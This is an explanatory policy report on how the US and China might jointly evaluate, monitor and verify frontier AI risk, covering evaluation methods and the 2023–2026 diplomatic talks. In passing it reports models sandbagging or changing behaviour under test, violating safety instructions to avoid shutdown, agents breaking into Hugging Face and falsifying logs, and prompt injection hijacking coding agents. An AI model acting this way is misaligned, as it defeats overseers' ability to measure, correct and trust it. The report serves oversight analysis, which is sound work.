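# How governments, including the United States and China, try to measure and monitor AI risk together

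## What governments would need to know about AI risk, and why rivals might measure it together

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. A few companies, most of them American or Chinese, train these models. The skill that lets a model repair a bank's software also lets it find ways to hack the bank. Governments want to know how dangerous the models are, and some have tried to find out together since the first AI safety summit, held at Bletchley Park in England in 2023.

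The United States and China are making the attempt with the most at stake. In September 2026 they agreed to hold a dialogue on advanced AI and to set up a channel for warning each other about AI incidents (Stan, 2026, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*). The Trump administration calls the subject "super intelligence", while Chinese texts call it AI. In November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release, according to *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), an account of his speech by the Russian state agency Sputnik.

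How much either government could learn from such an exchange depends on what anyone can measure. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026), a group of 40 experts convened by the United Nations, concluded in its first report that AI capabilities are advancing faster than the ability to measure or govern them. The panel said policymakers need evidence before they act, but may be too late by the time they have it.

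### Four activities that go under one name

When people talk about "testing" or "monitoring" AI, they can mean any of four activities, which an imaginary case can illustrate. In March, a company finishes a model, and its staff give it 200 hacking exercises in a sealed computer environment and count the successes. This is an evaluation, a structured test of what a model can do, or tends to do, under stated conditions. In May, the company releases the model and starts watching for customers who use it to probe hospital networks. This continuing observation is monitoring. In July, an agent, a system that uses the model to plan and act with software tools under little supervision, breaks into another firm's servers. The company tells its government, which is incident reporting. In August, a foreign government asks whether the company really ran the 200 exercises, and whether it ran them on the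 model now on sale. Answering requires verification, which means checking that another party's statements about its AI systems are true.

A government can be strong in one of these and very weak in another. Monitoring, for instance, works only where someone can see how a model is being used. A company that runs a model on its own servers can analyse the traffic, though the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI found no common standard for doing so while protecting users' privacy. Once a company publishes a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, anyone can run it where the company can't see how it is used.

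California requires AI developers to report critical safety incidents, and New York's law sets a reporting deadline of about 72 hours, according to *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI's Deadliest Risks* (2026), a Forbes article that the Geneva Centre for Security Policy republished. But no US federal law or rule specifically requires AI companies to tell the government about safety incidents or dangerous capabilities, as Lee and Hedlin point out in *Qué debe incluir un canal de seguridad en materia de IA*. The US government might therefore have little to share with China beyond what companies volunteer.

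Verification is the least developed of the four, and the word is used in two senses. The UN experts use "AI verification" to mean checking whether a system works as its makers intend, which they call an open challenge. In arms control, verification means checking another party's claims. Shih, Song and colleagues (2026), a group of Chinese and Western researchers, use the arms control sense in *US-China Verification of Frontier AI*. They argue that verification would let each country keep a shared safety commitment with more confidence that the other was keeping it too.

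### How an evaluation works

Evaluators cannot stage a harm such as an attack on a power grid, so they test models on tasks that stand in for it. CyberGym, an academic benchmark, has 1,507 tasks in which an agent must reproduce a known vulnerability in real software. Evaluators increasingly keep their task sets private, because a model that memorised published answers during training may score higher than it would on new problems of the same kind.

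The next step is elicitation, which means drawing out a model's best performance through prompts, tools, computing budget or further training. Evaluators then score the results. A computer can often score hacking tasks, because the target program either crashes or keeps running. In biology, an expert may have to judge whether a written procedure would work in a laboratory, which is slower and leaves room for disagreement.

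The evaluators then have to say how uncertain the result is. For a success rate *p* on *n* independent tasks, the standard error is √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*). The best preview models of 2026 scored 83.1% on CyberGym, which has 1,507 tasks, so the 95% interval is about two percentage points either way. With only 40 tasks, it would be about twelve. The formula accounts for random variation, but not for whether the tasks resemble the real harm or whether the evaluators got the model to do its best.

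That last doubt makes a low score hard to interpret. Suppose a model finds a working attack in one attempt out of twenty. Evaluators who allow one attempt per task will report a 5% success rate. An attacker who makes fifty independent attempts will succeed at least once with probability 1 − 0.95⁵⁰, or about 92%, provided they can recognise the attempt that worked. Hackers usually can, because a successful attack gives them access to the system.

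Better elicitation, such as improved tools and prompts, can shift results just as far. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, showed in 2024 that on certain agent tasks the differences due to elicitation were much larger than those between model versions. *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of academic AI evaluations, cites that result to argue that a capability claim without its elicitation details is only a claim about a test set-up. Developers do not always meet the standard either. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) grades companies partly on whether they have justified their elicitation as a match for what a real attacker would try. One company earned 50% on this criterion, with a policy that named prompt engineering, further training and software tools but gave no empirical grounds for thinking them enough.

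A model may also underperform on purpose. Some models can now tell a test from real use and change their behaviour in response, according to AAP's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks*, a release on an expert assessment chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI adds that a human could instruct a model to hold back during a test of dangerous capabilities. This possibility is awkward for rival states, because a government could use such instructions to make its country's model look harmless.

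A high score, honestly obtained, shows that a capability exists, but a low score shows only that these testers did not find it with the effort they made. *Restricting the Model, Missing the System* (2026) therefore treats a developer's result as a lower bound, which the developer should publish with its elicitation conditions. If two governments compare scores without comparing elicitation, they may mostly be comparing the skill of their testers.

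### What a shared institution would have to find out

Cyber misuse is the danger that evaluators can measure best, because they can directly test whether a model can find and exploit flaws in real software. On the CyberGym benchmark, the leading score rose from 22.6% to 83.1% in about a year. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI also describes flaws that preview models found outside benchmarks in the spring of 2026. One model found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system with a reputation for security, and a 16-year-old flaw in video software, in code that automated tools had run 5 million times without detecting the problem. These discoveries are better evidence than a benchmark score, because the answers could not have been in the training data. They don't show how a model would fare against defenders who watch and respond, or how much the same skill helps those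 defenders. Developers of the Firefox browser fixed roughly 20 to 30 security bugs a month in 2025 and 423 in April 2026, when they had help from advanced models.

Biological and chemical misuse is much harder to measure. A direct test would compare how far novices get in a laboratory, with and without a model, on the steps that lead to a weapon. No responsible tester can run that experiment to its end, so evaluators use written questions and harmless substitutes instead. The panel lists this among the areas where it cannot yet draw confident conclusions. It reports that studies show AI lowering the expertise such work requires, but that the extent of the risk remains poorly understood.

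The weakest measurements are of how likely models are to escape human control. Evaluators can build situations in which a model's instructions conflict with its continued operation, and in laboratories AI systems have violated safety instructions to avoid shutdown. These results show that the behaviour occurs, but not how often it occurs in ordinary use. Real incidents don't establish a frequency either. VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, citing Reuters, reports that in July 2026 nearly 700 agents built with OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a safety exercise and tried to hide their activity by falsifying logs. Estimating a probability from such a case would require knowing how many comparable runs passed without trouble, and the developers hold that figure. In a statement the United Nations (2026) released in July, Bengio, who also co-chairs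 the UN panel, said that science cannot at present guarantee that AI will not cause catastrophic harm as capabilities grow.

To test whether safeguards hold, a hired team tries to get past a model's protections with a fixed budget of time and skill, and counts its successes. In one set of tests, attackers hid instructions in documents and code that widely used AI coding agents read, and tricked the agents into running malicious commands in up to 84% of attempts. Such failures are easier to demonstrate than resistance, because a stronger team may later get past safeguards that held in a test. The International AI Safety Report, which Bengio chairs, calls it unclear whether current safeguards will suffice for more capable systems, as quoted in Computer Weekly's *Second ever international AI safety report published*. When a model's weights are published, anyone who downloads them can retrain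 the model to remove its safeguards, so a government learns little about the model itself from a test of the company's service. This matters particularly for China, because roughly 70% of the derivative models on Hugging Face now build on Chinese base models, according to Trivium China Podcast's *China Isn't Ignoring AI risk. It's rejecting America's Version of It*.

The speed of progress is easier to follow, at least in retrospect, though analysts need repeated measurements on one scale. Epoch AI, a research institute, combines about 40 benchmarks into an index, and the panel's charts show the best score rising by 8.1 points a year before April 2024 and by 15.3 points a year since. METR tracks the length of software and research tasks that agents can complete, measured by how long they take people. That length doubled about every 6.6 months until October 2024 and every 4.6 months afterwards.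 But a test can't separate a strong model from a stronger one once both score around 95%. The best models have reached that level on GPQA Diamond, a set of doctoral-level science questions, up from 36% in 2023. The Epoch and METR trends also depend largely on models that outsiders can access, so they may lag behind what companies use internally.

The two governments have to choose what counts as an incident, because no observation will settle it. GCSP suggests counting theft of model weights, autonomous cyberattacks that cause harm, failure of biological safeguards, deception that gets past safety measures, behaviour outside intended limits, and significant loss of control. Terms such as "significant" and "intended" would need numbers or examples before an official could apply them quickly. Specialists already differ on where the line is likely to fall. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese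 technology policy, told VOA that a likely trigger would be an agent gaining unauthorised access to websites or other internet resources in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expected a focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental attack that shuts down a hospital. The Hugging Face break-in fits Triolo's description well, but it fits Chan's much less obviously.

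### Who has the computing power, and who builds the models

Governments would also need to know where the computing power is. Training a frontier model takes large clusters of specialised chips, which fill buildings and use a great deal of electricity. According to the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, the United States held 75% of the computing power of the 500 largest known AI clusters in 2025, China 15% and the rest of the world 10%. Institutions based in the United States produced 59 notable AI models that year, those in China 35, and those elsewhere 13. Together, the two countries had 90% of the counted computing power and produced 94 of the 107 notable models.

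Both counts have limits. "Notable" is a wider category than "frontier", and the 500 largest known clusters exclude any that their owners have kept secret. Computing power indicates what a country could train, but not what it has trained or how the resulting systems behave. Regulators still like it as a first filter because they can state it as a number. South Korean rules use about 10²⁶ arithmetic operations in training as a reference point for high-performance systems, and GCSP reports that a Chinese standards framework has a tier near the same level. Regulators would need to revise any such threshold as better algorithms achieve more with less computing.

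Because frontier AI development is so concentrated, an arrangement between only two governments could cover most of it, while one that left out either of them would miss a large share. But private companies produced 91% of the notable models of 2025, and the panel found that government experts mainly receive the test data that developers choose to share. So each government would need to learn more about its own industry before it had much to share with the other.

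### Why rivals might measure together, and why they might refuse

The simplest argument for joint measurement is that the harm can cross borders. A pathogen or a runaway cyberattack that begins with one country's model can do damage in another. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) lists this first among the reasons rivals have cooperated on strategic technology. Sometimes the country that is ahead even shares technology with its rival. In the early 1960s the United States gave the Soviet Union the basic designs of permissive action links, devices that prevent an unauthorised nuclear detonation. Both sides gained from fewer accidents, and the early devices were simple enough to explain without compromising weapons secrets.

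Measuring risk together could also help rivals avoid misjudging each other. According to the headline of ABC News' *A global AI safety strategy depends on US-China cooperation* (2026), each country sees the other as the problem. A government that overestimates its rival's models may rush its own past safety checks, and one that underestimates them may be caught unprepared. Bucknall and colleagues cite the Open Skies Treaty, under which states fly unarmed surveillance aircraft over each other's territory with standardised sensors. Each side can trust the pictures because it knows the sensors, and an agreed evaluation method could create similar trust in AI test results. Accurate knowledge might not calm either side, though. Chris McGuire, a former US National Security Council official, holds that the United States leads but that China is close enough to believe it can catch up. A joint test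 that confirmed a narrow gap might spur both on.

One objection to measuring AI risk together is that it could expose dangerous information. A report on what a model can do in cyber operations describes a potential weapon, and a good test for biological misuse contains knowledge that governments keep secret for good reason. Cooperation might also make models more capable or help the rival more than oneself, and jointly built software could hide a back door. Bucknall and colleagues discuss all of these objections. In addition, the techniques that elicit a model's best performance in a test will also work for anyone who wants to use the model. *The US and China cannot slow the AI race* (2026), from the University of Technology Sydney, partly answers these objections by arguing that the United States can have a security interest in a safer race without trusting China, sharing frontier models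 with it or slowing down. That argument is persuasive for incident warnings and common definitions, but less so for proposals that one side examine the other's model.

Beijing has its own suspicions. A commentary in the state-run Global Times, *US should not view AI devt through lens of ‘hegemonic preservation’*, warns that the language of arms control could help lock in existing technological disparities, though it also favours cooperation on incident reporting and on tests for agents that exceed their permissions. Kendra Schaefer, an analyst of Chinese technology policy, argues on the Trivium China Podcast that China takes AI risk seriously but rejects the premise that its own progress is the danger. Based on its conduct over COVID-19, she thinks China might respond to a major incident by closing itself off. If so, the other side would lose information when it most needed it.

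Some people who don't object to cooperation still worry about false assurance. A joint finding that a model is safe would carry the authority of two governments, but it would also keep every weakness of the underlying evaluation. Officials might then relax controls because of a result that shows only the minimum the model can do. Publishing the score along with how testers tried to draw out the model's capabilities would help specialists, but probably not a minister who reads only the conclusion.

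Bucknall and colleagues distinguish coordination, in which parties pursue common goals separately and in parallel, from collaboration, in which they work jointly, as the American and British AI safety institutes did in a joint testing exercise. If Washington and Beijing each tested their own companies' models by a common method, neither would have to hand over a model, but each would have to trust the other's results. Testing the models together would make the results more credible but reveal more to the rival. Bucknall and colleagues consider research on verification mechanisms and shared protocols the most suitable area for cooperation between rivals, and progress there would help each side produce credible results while revealing less.

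## The US–China talks on AI risk, from 2023 to the Shenzhen summit of November 2026

The official talks between Washington and Beijing have not gone nearly as far as research on verification. In three years they have produced a sentence about nuclear weapons, a dialogue, a promise to set up an incident channel, and an understanding on military decisions that the two governments describe differently. The texts the governments published in September 2026 do not require either one to test a model or share test results with the other.

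### Woodside, Geneva and Lima

The talks go back to a meeting between Joe Biden and Xi Jinping at Woodside, California, in November 2023. The White House reported that the two leaders had "affirmed the need to address the risks of advanced AI systems" through talks between their governments. The Carnegie Endowment (2023), a Washington think tank, described the Chinese statement as vaguer. It called the agreement modest and noted that the talks' form and substance remained unclear.

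Officials met six months later, in Geneva in May 2024, and the meeting stalled. In a Brookings Institution commentary, *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, MacCarthy and Schonander (2026) blame a mismatch between the delegations. The United States sent technical experts under Tarun Chhabra, a special assistant at the White House, and Seth Center of the State Department. China sent political and foreign policy officials. The agenda was military uses of AI, but the conversation drifted to politics and trade. This is an American account, and China may have chosen diplomats on purpose, because the disputes it most wanted to raise were political.

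In November 2024 Biden and Xi met again, in Lima, Peru. Both leaders "affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons", according to the White House statement quoted in *Biden, Xi agree that humans, not AI, should control nuclear arms* (Renshaw and Hunnicutt). It was the first time the two countries had agreed on this, and it followed months in which China reportedly resisted any talks on nuclear arms, as *China says no to AI powered nukes* (Nover, 2024) recounts. The United States gave up little, because the Biden administration had already prohibited the use of AI to get around its launch procedures a month earlier. Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, told reporters that neither country had been about to hand its nuclear weapons over to AI, according to The Star's *Biden, Xi agree they won’t give AI control over nuclear weapons* (2024).

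MacCarthy and Schonander point out that the two governments negotiated when and where to announce the policy, but not whether to follow it. Each had its own reasons for the restraint and would presumably have exercised it alone. The statement also leaves "human control" undefined. If an officer has four minutes to approve a launch that software has recommended, a human makes the decision but has very little chance to question the recommendation. Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University in Beijing considers a total ban on AI in nuclear command and communications unrealistic, and wants the two countries to agree on red lines within those systems and on more detailed ways to assess the risks. He would also bring in Britain, France and Russia.

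Sun's proposals appear in *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*, a survey of Chinese opinion by the newsletter aisafetychina. The newsletter credits the Geneva meeting with producing the nuclear statement, the only concrete result of the Biden years, while another account says the meeting stalled. The two accounts are compatible, since diplomats often reach agreement after a bad meeting, but there is little evidence that the meeting led to the statement beyond the fact that the statement came later. After Geneva, the two governments held no formal talks on AI risk for two years.

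### Claude Mythos and the Beijing summit

Influential people in China asked for new talks before Washington showed much interest. At Davos in January 2026, Zhao Hai of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences called for the official dialogue to resume. A month later, at the Munich Security Conference, former vice foreign minister Fu Ying urged cooperation on catastrophic AI risks.

Washington's view changed in the spring. MacCarthy and Schonander date the turning point to 7 April, when the American company Anthropic announced that its new model, Claude Mythos, had found previously unknown software vulnerabilities and that it would not release the model to the public. Anthropic instead gave selected organisations access through Project Glasswing, so that they could strengthen their systems before attackers had similar tools. The project has since grown to 150 organisations in 15 countries, but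 includes no Chinese institutions. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, refused a Chinese think tank's request for access.

Mythos gave the two governments different reasons to talk. American officials worried about who else might obtain such a model. China had to consider that a foreign company could now find flaws in software Chinese institutions also use, while Chinese defenders could not use the same tool to look for them. In an essay published on the day Trump's visit began, the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations, one of the country's oldest foreign policy think tanks, cited Mythos as a sign of how fast general-purpose AI was advancing.

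Donald Trump visited Beijing from 13 to 15 May. Chinese Foreign Ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun said afterwards that the two presidents had agreed to launch an intergovernmental dialogue on AI, according to The Standard's *China, US should work together to promote AI development, governance*. Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* reports that the White House had not formally announced the dialogue at that point, though Trump and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had more or less confirmed it in interviews.

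Bessent said the aim was a protocol on best practices to keep powerful models from "nonstate actors". The Chinese announcement gave no details of scope. Before the summit, Xie Feng, China's ambassador in Washington, had spoken more generally of a "race to the top" on safety and of checking the brakes before setting off. The difference matters because nearly all Chinese models are open, so criminals can download them too. If Beijing accepted Bessent's aim literally, it might have to restrict how its companies distribute their models. MacCarthy and Schonander advise the United States against asking for this, because China would see it as an attempt to use safety talks to hold back its industry.

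Bessent thought the talks could begin within four to eight weeks, but they took four months to begin. In June the US government ordered Anthropic to restrict foreign access to Mythos and to Fable 5, a version with added safeguards that the company had released three days earlier. Anthropic responded by withdrawing Fable 5 from the public altogether. Washington later lifted the order for Fable 5 but continued to restrict Mythos 5 to approved American users. Also in June, Bessent told an audience in New York that the biggest AI risk for the United States was China getting ahead (Seth 2026, *America’s ‘biggest risk’ on AI is China getting ahead, Bessent says*).

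By July officials were planning talks for September, before Xi's visit to Washington. The talks would be the first on AI under Trump's administration, according to the Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026). Chinese state media and commentators were suspicious of the invitation. According to Asia Times (2026), they believed Washington wanted to talk because it feared losing its lead, especially after China formed AI partnerships with 28 countries at a conference in Shanghai that month. They also predicted the United States would tighten its technology controls further, which it did in November.

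### The two texts of September 2026

Bessent met China's vice premier, He Lifeng, on 20 September, four days before the Washington summit. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that Bessent used the weekend's meetings to work on the incident channel. China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) describes the exchanges as part of consultations on economic and trade issues. The AI talks in Geneva had drifted towards trade, and trade negotiators were now conducting them. These negotiators had the authority to make a deal, which the technical experts in Geneva may have lacked, but neither Bessent nor He Lifeng runs an organisation that tests models.

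The presidents wanted different things from the summit. Trump said that superintelligence would be a major subject, but signalled that he did not want to slow it down. Xi said that the two countries had a responsibility to keep AI "under human control", according to Business Today's *Trump Xi meet*. Xi's words sound more cautious, but neither president offered a pause. ABP Live's *Trump Hails ‘Very Productive’ Talks With Xi Jinping, Says ‘Tremendous Things’ Ahead* notes that both had resisted calls from parts of the American technology industry to slow development.

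The White House published its account of the results late on 25 September in a fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026). Tulsa Today's *Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026) reprints it with light edits. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs published the Chinese list the next day in *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026). The State Council, China's cabinet, appears to have used the same words on AI as the ministry, judging by the passage quoted in ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). The American and Chinese lines on AI read as follows.

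| Point | White House | Chinese government |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the dialogue | "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" | "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" |
| Status | The two countries "established" it | The two sides "agree on the establishment" of it |
| Purpose | To exchange views on "risks and benefits related to SI" | To exchange views on "risks and benefits related to AI" |
| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
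| Channel | Both "agreed to establish" one for "SI incidents" | Both "agree to establish" one for "AI incidents" |
| Terminology | The leaders agreed to say "super intelligence" rather than "artificial intelligence" | No such line |

The sentences match so closely that officials almost certainly agreed on one text and let each side insert its own name for the technology. They seem to have chosen other words carefully too. The White House's fact sheet on the May summit, *President Donald J. Trump Secures Historic Deals with China* (2026), gave "fairness and reciprocity" as the basis of the relationship. By September both governments had added "respect" before those words.

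Some of the remaining differences are small. "By November" allowed for an earlier meeting, and US Trade Representative Jamieson Greer said after the summit that officials planned another meeting within a month. The White House described the dialogue as already existing, while the Chinese government described an agreement to create it. But both wrote of the "next" exchange, so they apparently counted the September talks as the first.

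The line on terminology reflects a real disagreement. Trump wrote on social media that Xi "seemed to like" the new name. Mint's *US-China AI hotline?* reports that China's Foreign Ministry, when asked about this, said it attached importance to the American position and respected the American wording. The ministry neither confirmed nor denied that Xi had agreed to anything, and it kept using the term "AI".

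The choice of term could affect what the dialogue and the channel cover. Researchers usually use "superintelligence" to mean a system far more capable than people at almost everything. By that definition, few if any of the AI incidents of 2026 would qualify. The White House uses the term for "the applicable emerging technologies", without specifying which ones. An official who wanted to avoid reporting an embarrassing failure could argue that the system was not super intelligence. The Chinese term, "AI incidents", is too broad, since it could include minor events such as a delivery robot blocking a fire exit. The two governments can use different terms if they agree on a list of the events covered. As Berkowitz observed, it was unclear in September what kinds of incidents would justify using the channel.

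The purpose of the dialogue is even less specific. Two governments can exchange views on risks and benefits for years without either sharing a test result.

### What exchanging test methods would involve

Bessent went further on 10 November, in a speech to the National Committee on US-China Relations in New York. According to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), he expected the two sides to share "best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release" and to compare ways of keeping people in charge of the technology. Neither September text mentions testing. Bessent presented the exchange as an expectation, so his speech did not commit even Washington to it.

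He also warned against illusions about the differences between the two countries. World Journal's *貝森特：別對美中AI監管抱持幻想*, a Chinese-language report on the same speech, says he made no promise to limit the technology. It adds that Trump had recently told CBS that he did not oppose guardrails but did not want regulation to leave the United States second to China.

If the exchange happened as Bessent described it and began with cyberattacks, American and Chinese officials would each explain how they build a test, including what software the model may attack, how many attempts it gets, which tools it has and how the testers confirm a break-in. Each government could then run the other's procedure on its own companies' models. After a few rounds, a 40% success rate in Beijing might mean roughly the same thing as one in Washington.

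Each side could do all this and still tell the other nothing about its models. An exchange of practices does not set a risk threshold or require a government to test any particular model, share the results or act on bad ones. A government could present an excellent test in November and never run it on the model that its country's leading company releases in January.

The words "before their release" narrow the exchange further. If officials discussed only pre-release testing, they would miss the damage models can do while developers are still testing them, as the July break-in at Hugging Face showed, and the fact that users can retrain an open model after its release. The incident channel might help with break-ins, but neither the channel nor an exchange of practices provides for verification.

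The exchange would also be lopsided. American testers can download most Chinese models and check whether a method gives the result that Chinese officials claim. Chinese testers cannot do this with Mythos or other American models that companies run only on their own servers, so Beijing would have to take much more on trust. To reduce this imbalance, each side could demonstrate its method on an open model that both can download. Neither side would have to give the other access to a secret model, and both would learn whether their testers could reproduce each other's numbers. Beijing would still learn nothing directly about the strongest American systems.

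### The Shenzhen summit

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, at the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation summit. Bessent had said beforehand that the meeting would advance the new dialogue. Afterwards he told CNBC that the presidents had reached an understanding on military uses. He said humans "should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes" and SI should not be autonomous in "major military actions" (Rediff, *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations*, 2026).

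The Chinese account is different. Xi said the two countries should strengthen coordination to guard against AI's safety risks and ensure that AI always remains under human control, according to the Xinhua report in Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). His proposal was about AI in general and did not mention the military, and Xinhua did not report that Trump agreed to it.

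If Bessent's account is accurate, the understanding goes well beyond the Lima statement, which concerned only the use of nuclear weapons. But the Shenzhen wording comes from a television interview with one of the participants, whereas the Lima wording appeared in a White House statement. The Shenzhen wording also contains two different rules, one requiring that humans always be involved in military decisions and the other ruling out autonomy in *major* actions. An air-defence system that automatically fires at an incoming missile would break the first rule but might not break the second. Both armed forces would need to know which rule applied, and neither could easily check whether the other was following it, because the same weapon may have an automatic and a manual setting. The Chinese text of September had mentioned a planned memorandum between the two militaries on crisis communication,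 which might be a better place for such details than a summit.

The Shenzhen summit only partly fulfilled the September plan for an exchange in November. Bessent, the American official in charge of the dialogue, sat with Trump at the meeting, as did Secretary of State Marco Rubio. According to the Chinese readout cited in The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*, both governments promised more cooperation on AI and an action plan for "strategic stability". An exchange of best practices would need people who have run evaluations, though, and the presidents' discussion of AI is not evidence that specialists from the two countries compared their tests.

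The presidents expect to meet a fourth time in December, at the Group of 20 summit at Trump's Doral resort in Miami. They confirmed this in September, according to CNA's *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents*. They will have more urgent business there than AI risk. China's suspension of a ban on exporting gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States expires in late November, and the two countries' trade truce ends in January. Alicia Garcia Herrero, an economist at the bank Natixis, told the Straits Times that Xi's team now needed to "negotiate night and day" before Miami to stop a further round of American controls on chips.

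### The dispute over chips

On 16 November, three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department issued the latest American controls, which restrict remote access to certain advanced chips and servers. A company can train a model on chips it does not own by renting computing time over the internet from a data centre in another country. Limits on remote access can stop this, but limits on exporting the hardware do not. China's foreign and commerce ministries objected, and the commerce ministry threatened countermeasures if the two sides could not resolve the matter. The Straits Times reports that the Treasury and the State Department helped to draft the controls, so two of the officials who sat opposite Xi in Shenzhen were responsible for them.

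American officials say that chips are a separate subject. After the September summit, Greer called the best American chips "crown jewels" and said they had not been part of the negotiations. MacCarthy and Schonander want to keep chips separate from talks on AI safety, as does Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official who favours tighter chip controls. He argues that even tightening them sharply would not rule out cooperation on AI safety.

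It is harder to find anyone in China who treats AI risk and chip controls separately. A Fudan University analysis of the May summit discusses chip controls first and dwells on whether Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, would join Trump's delegation. After the Shenzhen summit, He Weiwen of the Center for China and Globalization told Global Times that Washington needed to take concrete steps to address the "negative factors" it had introduced. American specialists were watching chips too. DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved*, a forum that Stanford University published after the May summit, lists semiconductors among the issues to follow before September.

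Test results also matter to export policy, which makes the separation difficult even for officials who want it. MacCarthy and Schonander say the export controls are meant to limit the capabilities of Chinese models. If a Chinese official truthfully reported that a new model did nearly as well as Mythos in a cyber test, an American evaluator would treat the report as a safety finding, but an American export official would treat it as evidence that the controls have too many loopholes. The Chinese official can foresee this and has a reason to report a lower score or none at all. Exchanging only test methods avoids most of this problem, because a description of a test reveals little about any particular model. The problem would become acute as soon as the two sides began to exchange results.

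The dispute has not stopped the talks so far. Xi greeted Trump at the airport with a hug two days after the new rule came out, and the next day he called for more coordination on AI. Garcia Herrero says this is because Beijing blames divisions within the administration for the controls and regards Trump as its best hope of stopping them. If she is right, the AI dialogue is safe as long as Xi considers Trump useful on chips, and its future depends on that rather than on AI risk.

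### How much to ask of the talks

MacCarthy and Schonander think the talks will survive only if they stay small. They want specialists from the relevant agencies to meet often and work through a short list of technical risks: cyberattacks, help with biological, chemical or nuclear weapons, and errors that could cripple critical infrastructure. Each side would explain how it tests for these risks and what it does to reduce them. The talks would not cover restrictions on open models, access to American models or a binding treaty, and they would not involve bargaining of any kind. They borrow the word "parallel" from Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, who uses it to mean that each country takes precautions for its own reasons and tells the other about them.

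This approach suits rivals because it requires very little trust. If Chinese officials describe a good way to test whether a model helps with nerve agents, American testers can try it and keep it if it works, whatever they think of the Chinese government. The approach helps less when a precaution would slow a company down. If a thorough test would delay a new model by three months, the company, and probably its government, will ask whether its foreign competitors are waiting too. The two countries then need a mutual commitment and a way to verify it. MacCarthy and Schonander leave that for later, if it comes at all.

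McGuire wants the talks to aim for such commitments, in safety agreements that place some constraints on China's AI development and modest ones on American capabilities. VOA reports that he said at a panel discussion after the September summit that its limited results might already be close to the most the relationship could bear. He still saw value in a dialogue that helped each government understand the risks. He and the Brookings writers would probably support the same meetings next year, but they disagree about the purpose. Beijing is more likely to accept the Brookings version than talks whose stated purpose is to constrain China.

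Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, takes a position between the two. He thinks the governments could define red lines on issues such as AI-enabled cyber operations, biosecurity and model theft, and use them to manage crises. MacCarthy and Schonander consider this too much for the next phase, but they agree with him about who should attend. Rumours circulated over the summer that China might send Cai Qi, a member of the Politburo Standing Committee, the Communist Party's highest body. Triolo argued that a politician of that rank would help only if both sides also brought people who know cyber operations, intelligence work and AI laboratories.

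The Chinese experts in the aisafetychina survey, who don't speak for their government, mostly agree more with Brookings than with McGuire. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University calls a sweeping framework unrealistic and prefers narrow areas where both countries clearly share a risk. Among other things, she worries that a government might mistake a malfunctioning AI system for a deliberate attack. Cai Cuihong of Fudan University would exchange evaluation methods and incident reports, but only on equal terms. She says China would not accept a passive role in a risk assessment system that the United States designed alone. She also objects to using AI security as a reason to restrict open models, cloud services or scientific exchange, and she wants developing countries to help govern AI. Under the Brookings proposal, other countries would join later, once the bilateral talks had matured.

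Cai's condition of equal terms may be the hardest to meet. American testers have access to Chinese models, but the best American models are closed to Chinese testers, and MacCarthy and Schonander accept Triolo's judgment that Chinese access is "politically radioactive" in Washington. Xiao's proposal avoids this problem by having the two governments rehearse AI emergencies, together or in parallel. Officials could work through an invented case, such as an agent from one country disabling a hospital network in the other, and decide whom they would call and what they would be willing to say. They would not need access to anyone's model, but they would have to agree on what counts as an emergency.

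## How an AI incident channel between Washington and Beijing could work

The main open question about the incident channel is what counts as an emergency. The September texts also name no office to run the channel and set no rules for what a warning must contain or how soon it must arrive. Bessent has described the channel only in rough terms. On 20 September he said the United States had proposed a notification system for AI incidents that could threaten national security, according to The Straits Times' *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*. In November he described it as a direct channel for serious incidents.

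Stan reports that Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, wrote that dialogue on AI "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". A channel run by an international body is therefore very unlikely under Trump, which leaves a direct channel between the two governments.

### From detection to a closed case

If an American company is training an agent and the agent breaks into a computer at a Chinese port while looking for data, someone at the company has to notice. The logs will record the break-in along with everything else that thousands of agents did that week.

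The company then reports to the US government. Paul Triolo told VOA that each country would first need a domestic system requiring its major AI companies to report serious incidents. The two governments would then have to agree on how serious an incident must be before they tell each other. Without the domestic system, officials in Washington might learn what happened at the port from news reports.

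American officials next compare the report with the threshold, which requires people who can read an agent's logs. Triolo suggests dedicated technical staff in either existing AI safety institutions or new regulatory bodies. If the event crosses the threshold, the officials send Beijing a notice. It can be short, covering what happened and when, which computers the agent reached, whether it has stopped, and whom to call.

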